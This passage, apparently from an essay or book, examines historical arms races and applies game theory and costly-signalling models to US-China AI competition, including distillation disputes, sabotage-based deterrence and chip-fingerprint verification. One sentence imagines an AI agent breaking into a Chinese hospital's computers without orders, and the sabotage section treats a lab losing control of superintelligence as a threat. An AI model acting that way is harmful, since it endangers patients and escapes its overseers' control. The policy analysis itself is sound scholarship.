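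By then more than 100,000 people were working on the American bomb, and the news hardly slowed them. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined because he feared a German bomb, left when he heard there wasn't going to be one. He is the only scientist known to have resigned for that reason. The first test took place ten weeks after Germany surrendered. The Americans had judged Hitler's intentions correctly, but their mistake about his bomb probably gave the world nuclear weapons years earlier.

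The project also left a rare record of how much risk a racer would take to beat a hated enemy. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who ran part of the project, wrote in his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956) that it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. He later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance was above about three in a million. On the scale used in the race models, that is an enmity of 0.000003. (Compton said this long afterwards, and his colleagues soon calculated that such a fire was practically impossible, so nobody had to make the choice.)

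The missile gap began with Khrushchev's boasts, a bluff meant to frighten the Americans. American intelligence estimates in the late 1950s allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, but the Soviets had only 4 in 1961. The Air Force, which stood to get the missiles America built in response, gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy gave much lower ones.

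John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the United States trailed the Soviet Union in missiles. Within a year his government knew from satellite photographs that this was false, but it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in a 1967 speech that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. By 1970 the Soviets had more intercontinental missiles than the Americans, partly as a result of the American buildup.

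Haydn Belfield compares these two cases in *Are You Really in a Race?* (2022), through the lives of Szilard and of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans while believing in the missile gap. Both men helped speed up a race because they thought the other side was ahead. Both programmes continued after better information had removed their original justification. By then, factories, budgets and careers depended on them.

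President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention banning the development and stockpiling of such weapons. The Soviets then secretly expanded their own programme under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, its deputy director, writes in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. In December 1991 he toured American sites looking for a hidden programme and found none.

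The Americans may have planted the idea themselves. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports that American work on biological weapons was continuing. It is hard to know how much these reports mattered. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), also describe ambitious Soviet scientists who promoted the weapons to get money for molecular biology.

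Whatever its causes, the Soviet programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, even though the United States had already quit the race. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The known victims of the race were Soviet citizens. According to Alibek, one shift at the plant had removed a clogged filter and the next started the machinery without it.

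### When suspicion was right

The Americans who suspected the Soviets of breaking the convention were right. When Washington asked about Sverdlovsk in 1980, Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found this explanation plausible at the time. In 1992 he led a team to the city and showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

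In 1981, however, Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviets and their allies of using a toxin weapon called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Meselson and other scientists found that the yellow spots were mostly bee droppings. Within two years, Washington had made a sound accusation and a very doubtful one against the same rival. Meselson, a careful scientist, was too trusting about the first and rightly sceptical about the second. Someone who habitually trusted the Soviets, or habitually suspected them, would have misjudged one of the two cases.

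The Americans had stopped and the Soviets hadn't, but the convention had no inspections, so neither side could confirm what the other was doing. Some violations are easier to see. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in a place where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space. In 1989, when Gorbachev was already trying to end the rivalry, his foreign minister admitted that the radar broke the treaty.

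### Do arms races lead to war?

None of these races led directly to war between the rivals, but three or four cases can't show how dangerous arms races usually are. Political scientists have therefore studied larger sets of disputes. Michael Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, looked at 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965 and found that those preceded by an arms race nearly always ended in war. Paul Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, repeated the count and found almost no link between arms races and war.

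| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |

Much of the difference between Wallace's and Diehl's results comes from how they counted the two world wars. Wallace counted each pair of states that fought as a separate case, so a single war could appear many times in his data. Diehl merged such cases and used a simpler definition of an arms race, in which both sides had to raise military spending by about 8 percent a year for three years. In his count, ten of the thirteen wars happened without an arms race. Disputes that followed an arms race still became wars more often than other disputes, but there were only twelve such disputes, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

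Susan Sample (1997) reworked the data in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* and again found that build-ups made war more likely and that nuclear weapons made it less likely. But all three studies start with disputes, so they would miss any arms race that frightened both sides into avoiding disputes altogether. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison (2005) avoided this problem by starting with a list of rival states instead. They found that rivals that raced had more disputes and wars than rivals that did not.

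It is harder to tell whether the arms cause the wars. Suppose that arms have no effect on war, and that half of all pairs of rivals are bitter and half are mild. Suppose also that 80 percent of the bitter pairs race and 40 percent fight, while 20 percent of the mild pairs race and 5 percent fight. Then 33 percent of the racing pairs will fight, compared with 12 percent of the others. Racing will appear to nearly triple the risk of war, but only because bitterness makes both racing and fighting more likely.

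Comparing only rivals helps, but some rivals are more bitter than others, and states also arm because they expect a war or are planning one, as Germany did in the 1930s. The statistics therefore support treating an arms race as a warning sign, at least before the nuclear age, but they don't show how many wars an agreement to stop arming would have prevented. They also measure military spending, so they are of little use for judging a race whose main danger is an accident.

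### The United States and China

The American government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 to keep its lead. To get around the restrictions, some Chinese companies rent chips in other countries. Many also use distillation, in which a developer trains a cheap model on the answers of a stronger one.

A Reuters review of more than 300 documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that distillation had spread from Chinese universities into mainstream industry. In one early example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers who are short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

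In July 2026 American trade officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators at talks in Chengdu and warned that some of it could be theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments. Washington threatened sanctions the same month, and Beijing replied by accusing American companies of training on Chinese examples, as The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026) describes.

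In September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made the accusation formal in a joint advisory on what they called industrial-scale distillation. They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called this the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

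China's commerce ministry answered the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a common practice that American companies also use on Chinese models, and accused the United States of "anxiety and double standards". The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, and offered talks in the same statement.

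In reply, the Chinese side disputes what distillation means more than whether it happens. The factual disagreement is about how far distillation explains why Chinese models have narrowed the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

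Even if the agencies are right about the scale, distillation is weak evidence that China is hostile, because a company that only wanted to sell a good, cheap model would do it too. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that China is hostile by preference, that a hostile China's companies would certainly distil on this scale, and that a peaceful China's companies would do so 80 percent of the time. The official's estimate should then rise only to 12 percent, by the formula used earlier for misread acts. Chip controls are likewise weak evidence to a Chinese official that America is hostile, since an America that only wanted security would probably restrict chips as well.

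Both sides have nonetheless drawn stronger conclusions, and each step has given the other side a reason for its next one. Chip controls make distillation more valuable, which in turn makes the controls look too weak. The United States tightened the controls again on 16 November, the day President Trump left for a meeting with Xi Jinping. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, describes new rules that require overseas data centres serving Chinese companies to identify their users, and that require extra licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

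The two governments have talked more as they have accused each other more, whereas an ordinary hostility spiral would have ended such meetings. At a summit in Washington in September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI. Before the November meeting the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would cover ways of testing models and help avoid misunderstandings, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

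The incident channel is a sensible response to the problem Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe, in which a single misread act can start a long conflict because neither side knows it began with a mistake. If an AI agent run by an American company broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, American officials could quickly call to explain that nobody had ordered it. The channel does nothing to slow AI development, and Trump has not wanted it to. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

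When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced the agreement in an interview covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The two leaders still disagree on wider rules. On the day they met, Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

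### Does talk of a race create one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. Such talk makes other countries look like threats and careful policy look like weakness, so it can encourage people to cut corners on safety and start a real race.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build superintelligence, and that American technology leaders and security officials had spread the idea that it was. If American policy treats the race as real, China may conclude that it has to join.

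Race talk changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma but can be decisive in a stag hunt. In the earlier example with a 20 percent chance of disaster, a selfish government should pause if it thinks there is at least a 44 percent chance that its rival will pause too. If years of race talk lower its officials' estimate from 60 to 30 percent, it will race, although nothing in the rival country has changed. Jing and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this. A negative television interview seemed to make Americans more aggressive towards Chinese players, though the result was not quite statistically significant.

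The evidence about China since 2025 is mixed. The documents that Reuters reviewed show Beijing encouraging distillation to make AI cheap and easy to use in factories, which is consistent with Ó hÉigeartaigh's account. But Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was working towards artificial superintelligence. Foreign intelligence services may not distinguish between a company's ambitions and its government's plans.

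Official statements about superintelligence have become harder to interpret because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" as its ordinary name for AI. The White House said that Xi had agreed to the term, and Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the new talks are therefore called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". An official who says that the country must win in superintelligence may mean only that it should sell more chatbots.

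Those who think the rivalry is real reply that it would exist even if no one talked about it. AI already matters for war and espionage, and governments would want an advantage in both even without talk of superintelligence. Bessent argues that a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. On this view, a country that slowed down would lose its lead to a rival that has not promised to stop.

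The biological weapons case is the best historical support for this position. The United States gave up its biological weapons and signed a treaty banning them, while the Soviet Union secretly ran the largest programme of its kind. Still, the United States lost very little by its restraint, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and the Soviet Union never gained a usable advantage from its programme. Someone who thinks AI will give a decisive military lead can fairly answer that being cheated would do far more harm this time.

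The distillation accusation fits less well with the fear of being overtaken. If copying American models is the core of Chinese development, an American slowdown would leave China less to copy. The Shanghai researchers warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. China might still catch up during a pause and then carry on alone, but it would have to do the hardest part without American models to learn from. Officials who say China depends on American models need to explain how it would also race ahead without them, if they claim that too.

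I find no way to settle the dispute from speeches.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Two proposals try to avoid the problem by not depending on goodwill. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the more aggressive one in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They think voluntary pauses cannot stop governments that see AI as a route to military dominance, but fear of sabotage might.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state rushes to build superintelligence and loses control of it, every other state is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate the others. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project in either case, and they have the means, from cyberattacks that quietly spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. Since every state knows this, none should dare to make an open bid for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the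 mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe that it already roughly describes the situation.

Under nuclear deterrence, however, a state threatens to respond to something unmistakable, such as the destruction of a city. A state that relies on sabotage has to act before the dangerous system exists, based on what it believes is happening in a rival's laboratory. The missile gap shows how wrong such beliefs can be. The mistake in 1960 led to a thousand unnecessary missiles, and a similar mistake under a policy of sabotage could lead to an attack.

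Suppose one in twenty large AI projects is really a bid for dominance, and intelligence services flag all of these but also a tenth of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 50 dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones, so about two thirds of the alarms would be false. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this difficulty and count defining thresholds and watching rival projects among the hard problems that technical work alone can't solve.

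In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI could not give a state a reliable way to destroy a rival's nuclear forces, partly because nobody could test such an attack in the real world. Karl Mueller adds that this may not be enough to keep the peace, because a leader who wrongly believed a rival was about to escape nuclear deterrence might still strike first.

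Mueller considers how a state could protect its AI projects from attack. It could harden or hide them, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals. Retaliation is a weak threat against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know who did it. Hardening recreates the security dilemma, because a state that buries its data centres for protection looks as if it is preparing the bid that its rivals have threatened to stop.

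The contributors disagree about whether a faster race would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period in which nobody knows what the other side has, so a quick, open race might be safer than a slow, secretive one. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because it makes companies and countries careless. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but racers who fear sabotage or theft have good reason to keep their work secret.

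Hendrycks and colleagues propose making deterrence safer by having states agree on steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities, and let each other see what happens inside the centres. Such openness would require much of the trust or inspection that a treaty would.

### An agreement that each side can check

Rivals can make an arms agreement without trusting each other's promises if inspections would reveal a breach in time to respond. But in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue that few arms agreements exist because inspections thorough enough to confirm that a state is complying may also reveal enough to help its rival attack it. Less thorough inspections would leave the state able to cheat.

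The conflict has already blocked one treaty on a technology with both civilian and military uses. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the biological weapons convention, partly because the inspections might expose defence work and companies' trade secrets. The convention still has no inspectors, although the Soviets had broken it for two decades.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has no civilian use, but the same AI model may be used both to write advertisements and to plan air strikes, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economy and its armed forces.

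Technical methods can reduce how much inspectors need to see. Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed one in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* AI chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors could check that the fingerprints on a sample of chips matched the records. Inspectors could then tell whether a run had broken the agreed limits, without taking the model away.

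Sampling makes this less intrusive than it sounds. Suppose a country secretly uses 2 percent of its declared chips for a banned run. Inspectors who check 150 chips at random have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the misused chips, even if the country has millions of chips.

Under Shavit's scheme, inspectors cannot sample chips in a data centre they don't know about, so someone must also track chips from the factory. That is easiest while a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, the United States will no longer be able to count China's chips by counting American exports. Export controls may therefore preserve an American lead for some years while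 making a later agreement harder to check.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that a "cartel" of leading states and companies make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring separate hardware or watermarks that others can verify, rather than try to control AI in general. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid losing access to markets. The proposal could help with an understanding like the one reached in Shenzhen, which covers only military decisions. It would do less about a race to superintelligence, because the companies leading that race build civilian models.

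## Forgiveness and reassurance as ways out of a spiral

An arms agreement needs two willing sides, but one side can try to stop a spiral by itself. It can decide not to retaliate for an apparent attack, or give something up to show that it means no harm. Whether this works depends on what the rival wants and whether the two sides will meet again.

### How one accident echoes

The best-known strategy for repeated play is tit for tat: cooperate in the first round, then copy whatever the other player did last. Let *T* be the payoff from exploiting a cooperator, *R* from mutual cooperation, *P* from mutual defection and *S* from being exploited. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, gives the condition under which nobody can do better against tit for tat than by playing it too. The chance of another round must be at least as large as both

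(*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*) and (*T* − *R*) / (*R* − *S*).

The first fraction makes it unprofitable to defect forever, and the second makes it unprofitable to defect every other round. Both are 50 percent with the payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose two players are cooperating and A defects once by accident. The table shows what happens next under three strategies.

| Round | Tit for tat | Contrite tit for tat | Pavlov |
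|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A defects by accident | A defects by accident | A defects by accident |
| 2 | B defects | B defects | both defect |
| 3 | A defects | both cooperate | both cooperate |
| 4 | B defects | both cooperate | both cooperate |

Under tit for tat, B punishes A for the accident, A punishes B for the punishment, and they keep taking turns. Each player's payoff alternates between 1 and −0.5, averaging 0.25 instead of 0.5. Another accident may restore cooperation, but it is just as likely to leave both defecting every round. In the long run, each cooperates only half the time, however rare accidents are.

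A contrite player knows that it defected by accident, so it accepts one punishment without retaliating. A Pavlov player repeats its last choice if that choice brought a high payoff and switches if it didn't. Two Pavlov players recover quickly from an accidental defection, but a Pavlov player facing a constant defector cooperates every other round.

A generous player forgives some defections. If both players forgive a third of defections at random, one accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average. If they forgive a tenth, it leads to nine. But too much generosity invites exploitation. With these payoffs and an 80 percent chance of another round, a selfish partner does better by defecting every time if the player forgives more than 37.5 percent of defections.

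Contrition has a different weakness. It works when A knows it has done wrong, but not when B has misread a peaceful act. A then sees B's punishment as unprovoked and retaliates, and the two take turns retaliating as before. Generosity still works, because a generous player doesn't need to know who was at fault. It therefore suits the conflicts Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe, in which neither side knows how the other has read its actions.

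### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. The first tournament had 14 entries and the second had 63. Tit for tat, submitted by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won both. It can't outscore its opponent in any single match, but it scored well with almost all of them.

The least forgiving strategy cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects forever. It came seventh in the first tournament and 52nd in the second, where it did worst of the 39 programs that never defected first, even though it is in theory the strongest possible deterrent. Axelrod explains that other programs sometimes defected to test whether they would be punished, with no advance information about how severe the punishment would be.

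In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving programs to run again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 percent of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in the original, won 31 percent. His program plays much like tit for tat but has ways to escape repeated retaliation, and every 25 rounds it checks whether its opponent is too hostile to be worth cooperating with.

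When Knight and colleagues made one move in a hundred go wrong, tit for tat fell below tenth place and the average rate of cooperation dropped from 75 to 65 percent. The new winner cooperated 61 percent of the time, less than the average and less than tit for tat. Knight and colleagues add that this test is a little unfair, because many of the programmers would have prepared for accidents if they had known about them.

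In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) tested strategies that allow for accidents. They report that generous tit for tat does very well when the other players have not adapted to them, and that contrite tit for tat does even better when they have. Pavlov did badly against the programs from the second tournament.

None of these strategies is best against everyone. When Knight and colleagues ran a tournament of 272 strategies with no accidents, most of the leaders were computer-trained programs that cooperated with each other and seem to have exploited weaker opponents. The best of Axelrod's original entries came sixteenth. The winners fit advice from earlier research to be generous when accidents are common, quick to punish in short matches, and "a little envious".

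### How forgiving people are

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round there was a seven in eight chance of another. In the main versions, the computer reversed one move in eight at random. Players learned when their own move had been reversed, but not when their partner's had.

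Selfish players had no way to sustain cooperation in the version where it brought the smallest gains, and people cooperated 32 percent of the time. In the other main versions, they cooperated between 49 and 61 percent of the time, and those who played cooperative strategies earned more than those who didn't.

Accidents made people much slower to retaliate. In the versions of the game where cooperation could last, people cooperated in 63 to 77 percent of the rounds immediately after their partner's first defection, compared with only 13 to 42 percent in similar games without accidents. Popular strategies included waiting for two defections in a row before punishing.

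This patience made sense. Suppose one move in eight goes wrong, and a player starts out thinking that half of all partners always try to defect and the other half always try to cooperate. If the player sees two cooperative moves and then a defection, there is only a 12.5 percent chance that the partner is a defector.

People were less ready to make up after cooperation had broken down. They returned to cooperating in 18 to 33 percent of the following rounds, compared with 6 to 28 percent in the games without accidents. Many others always defected, a strategy that did badly when most partners were willing to cooperate.

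Fudenberg and colleagues also had players divide money with a stranger, to test whether forgiving players were simply kinder. When the payoffs strongly favoured cooperation, kindness did little to explain who cooperated. People seem to have forgiven because it earned them more money, so an actor may behave forgivingly without caring about its rival. FORRT's replication database entry, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, records that Colin Camerer and colleagues successfully repeated the study in 2016.

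### Reciprocity in a race that ends

A repeated game with no known end is a poor model of a race to a decisive technology. The Anh Han, one of the researchers behind the race experiment with "Safe" and "Unsafe" choices, had earlier studied a similar race with Pereira and other colleagues. *To regulate or not* (2019) models 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy those who earn more.

Each developer follows one of three strategies: always take precautions, never take them, or reciprocate, which means starting safely and then copying the rival. Unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast and save the cost of precautions. Both developers earn income in every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. But a developer who never takes precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

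When the finish is near, almost all of a developer's payoff comes from the prize. If all developers are unsafe, they win prizes 1.5 times as fast as if all were safe, but keep them only if there is no disaster. As a group, they therefore do better by being safe if the risk of disaster is above a third. But an unsafe developer paired with a safe one takes the whole prize, so safety spreads by imitation only if the risk is above 78 percent.

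That figure comes from comparing two strategies at a time, and it is the same whether always-unsafe developers face always-safe ones or reciprocators. Reciprocators do no better than always-safe developers because their rival gets half a step ahead in the first round. They then cut safety too, but both sides now move at the same speed, so the reciprocators never catch up.

When the finish is far off, income from each round matters more than the prize. A reciprocator loses a little in the first round and then keeps level. The table gives the thresholds for both cases. For the distant finish, it uses Han and colleagues' formulas, assuming a market worth 4 per round, precautions that cost 1, and no chance of catching unsafe developers.

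| Risk of disaster above which... | Finish near | Finish far off |
|---|---|---|
| developers earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe | 33% | 50% |
| always-safe developers win out over always-unsafe ones | 78% | 64% |
| reciprocators win out over always-unsafe ones | 78% | 25% |

So reciprocity can sustain safety in a long race, even at risks where unconditional caution would die out. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (2019), an earlier version of the model, calls reciprocity "irrelevant" when the race is close to its end. It also concludes that announcing the imminent arrival of general AI may lead developers to drop precautions.

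The 25 percent figure makes reciprocators look better than they are, though. They cut safety from the second round onwards when they face an unsafe rival, but the formula leaves out the risk of disaster this creates for them. If a rival's disaster also wipes out the reciprocators' own earnings, their threshold rises to 50 percent. The thresholds for a near finish don't change.

Another problem is that "better" here means better for the developers, since the model leaves out everyone else. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in a long race, because reciprocators may be more careful than is profitable for the group. That advice would be dangerous if a disaster also harmed people outside the race.

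More competitors make the problem worse. With five developers, safe development prevails in a near race only if the risk is above 94 percent, because a single unsafe developer can win the prize. It also matters who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) find much less unsafe behaviour when a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few.

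If copying an unsafe rival is too slow a response, a safe developer might slow the rival down instead. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues suggest doing this by reporting misconduct or refusing to share knowledge. They assume that punishment also slows the punisher. If it is severe enough to stop both developers, safe behaviour can prevail at any risk above a third. Developers could also help safe rivals go faster, which avoids the danger of punishing risks worth taking.

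### Concessions that a hostile actor would not make

Forgiveness can stop an accident from setting off repeated retaliation, but it does little about a rival who was already suspicious. That rival needs evidence that the other side is peaceful. Talk alone can't provide it, so the peaceful side has to do something that would require too great a sacrifice from a hostile one.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that reassurance is possible when trustworthy actors are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd's 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, develops the theory and applies it to the Cold War.

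With the payoffs used earlier for mistrust, a peaceful actor will hold back only if it thinks there is at most a one in three chance that its rival is hostile. In this example, B thinks there is a 40 percent chance that A is hostile, so B is going to attack. A is in fact peaceful and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B is hostile.

Without a concession, A and B go to war, which is worth 0 to A. If a concession would convince B that A is peaceful, a peaceful A would have an 80 percent chance of peace, worth 1, and a 20 percent chance of being attacked while holding back, worth −1. The expected value is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so a peaceful A will accept a loss of up to 0.6 to reassure B. A hostile A would use B's trust to attack. If a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to it, B's trust is worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

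A concession therefore proves that A is peaceful if it means giving up between 0.4 and 0.6. A hostile A would also give up 0.3, so B would learn nothing from that, and even a peaceful A would not give up 0.7.

The range depends on how far A trusts B:

| A's estimate that B is hostile | Most a hostile A would pay | Most a peaceful A would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
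| 30% | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 33% | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A can overcome any amount of suspicion in B by making a concession, as long as A's own mistrust of B is below one third. Concessions also fail if a hostile A would be very greedy. For example, a hostile A that would get 1 from a surprise attack would give up as much as 0.8 to win B's trust, which is more than a peaceful A would give up, so a concession can't show B that A is peaceful.

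A peaceful actor can also reassure a rival by giving up something it barely needs, as long as a hostile actor would need it much more. An army that never intends to cross a river loses little by scrapping its bridging equipment. If a peaceful A would lose 0.1 by doing this and a hostile A would lose 0.5, the concession will convince B in the example.

Scholars disagree about how often real states can find such a signal. According to Yoder and Haynes (2020), offensive realists hold that states must assume the worst about each other, while another camp holds that peaceful states should always be able to find a signal costly enough to be believed but safe enough to send. Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and reported strong support for it.

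### Osgood's programme

The psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a practical version of reassurance decades earlier, in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction, or GRIT.

Under GRIT, one side publicly announces a series of conciliatory steps and explains that it wants to reduce tension. It carries out each step on schedule and in a way the rival can check, whether or not the rival has promised anything. It invites the rival to respond but lets the rival choose how. The first steps are small, and later ones grow only if the rival responds. Throughout, it keeps enough force to retaliate and answers any attack firmly but without escalating.

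Taking several steps makes sense because a single one seldom proves much. Suppose B thinks there is an 80 percent chance that A is hostile, and that a hostile A would make any given concession half the time, while a peaceful A would always make it. One concession lowers B's estimate to 67 percent, a second to 50, and a third to 33, which is just low enough for B to hold back in the example above. But each step must provide new evidence, and three versions of the same easy gesture would count as little more than one.

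In GRIT, unlike tit for tat, one side makes conciliatory moves first and continues for a while even if the other side doesn't respond. GRIT can therefore end a conflict in which both sides already expect the worst, whereas two tit-for-tat players who are both defecting will keep defecting until one makes a mistake.

From the 1970s on, the psychologist Svenn Lindskold and colleagues tested the idea with students playing prisoner's dilemmas against a programmed opponent. Students generally cooperated more when the opponent announced conciliatory moves and followed through than when it silently played tit for tat. *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT* (1983) found this even among students who had played competitively at first.

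The experiments suggest that the announcement matters, perhaps because it helps the other player interpret the move. But unlike national leaders, the students had no army, no voters and no history with the opponent. The opponent was also a program, so it could not act out of fear or face a revolt by its own hardliners.

### Kennedy in 1963

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, President Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. He promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, and announced new talks in Moscow on a test ban.

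Soviet newspapers printed the whole speech, and the government stopped jamming most Voice of America broadcasts. Ten days later the two countries agreed to set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow. In August they signed a treaty with Britain banning all nuclear tests except those underground, and in October Kennedy approved a large sale of wheat to the Soviets. In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these events as a test of theories like Osgood's.

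The sequence fits GRIT well, but there are other explanations. The Cuban missile crisis had brought both countries close to nuclear war eight months before, so both leaders had reason to want calm. Khrushchev was quarrelling with China and stood to benefit from better relations with the West. The two sides had also been negotiating a test ban since 1958.

Kennedy's promise did not require much sacrifice, either, because the United States had finished a long series of atmospheric tests the previous November. By Kydd's reasoning, a hostile America might well have made the same promise, so the promise should have changed few Soviet minds about American aims. It may have helped mainly by giving two leaders who already wanted an agreement a convenient moment to reach one.

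The improvement was also limited. Both countries kept testing underground, and the Soviet missile build-up of the 1960s went ahead. Kennedy died in November and Khrushchev lost power the next year, so nobody knows how far the exchange would have gone.

### Gorbachev from 1985

Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions began small and became much larger. In August 1985, five months after taking power, he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the Americans to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed the offer as propaganda and kept testing. Gorbachev extended the halt several times before resuming tests in February 1987.

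Gorbachev then accepted a treaty on medium-range missiles, signed in December 1987, under which the Soviets destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the Americans and let American inspectors onto their bases. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men. The cuts included thousands of tanks in eastern Europe, along with assault troops and river-crossing units, which an army needs mainly for an attack. Soviet troops left Afghanistan two months later. In 1989 he let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall without sending in the army.

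Western opinion changed roughly as the theory of costly signals predicts. The Soviet pause in nuclear tests, which a hostile leader could easily have ordered, persuaded few people in Washington. A leader who planned to dominate Europe would be unlikely to give up the countries from which he could invade it. Even so, the new Bush administration spent the first months of 1989 reviewing its policy, and some officials suspected Gorbachev was trying to divide the Western alliance.

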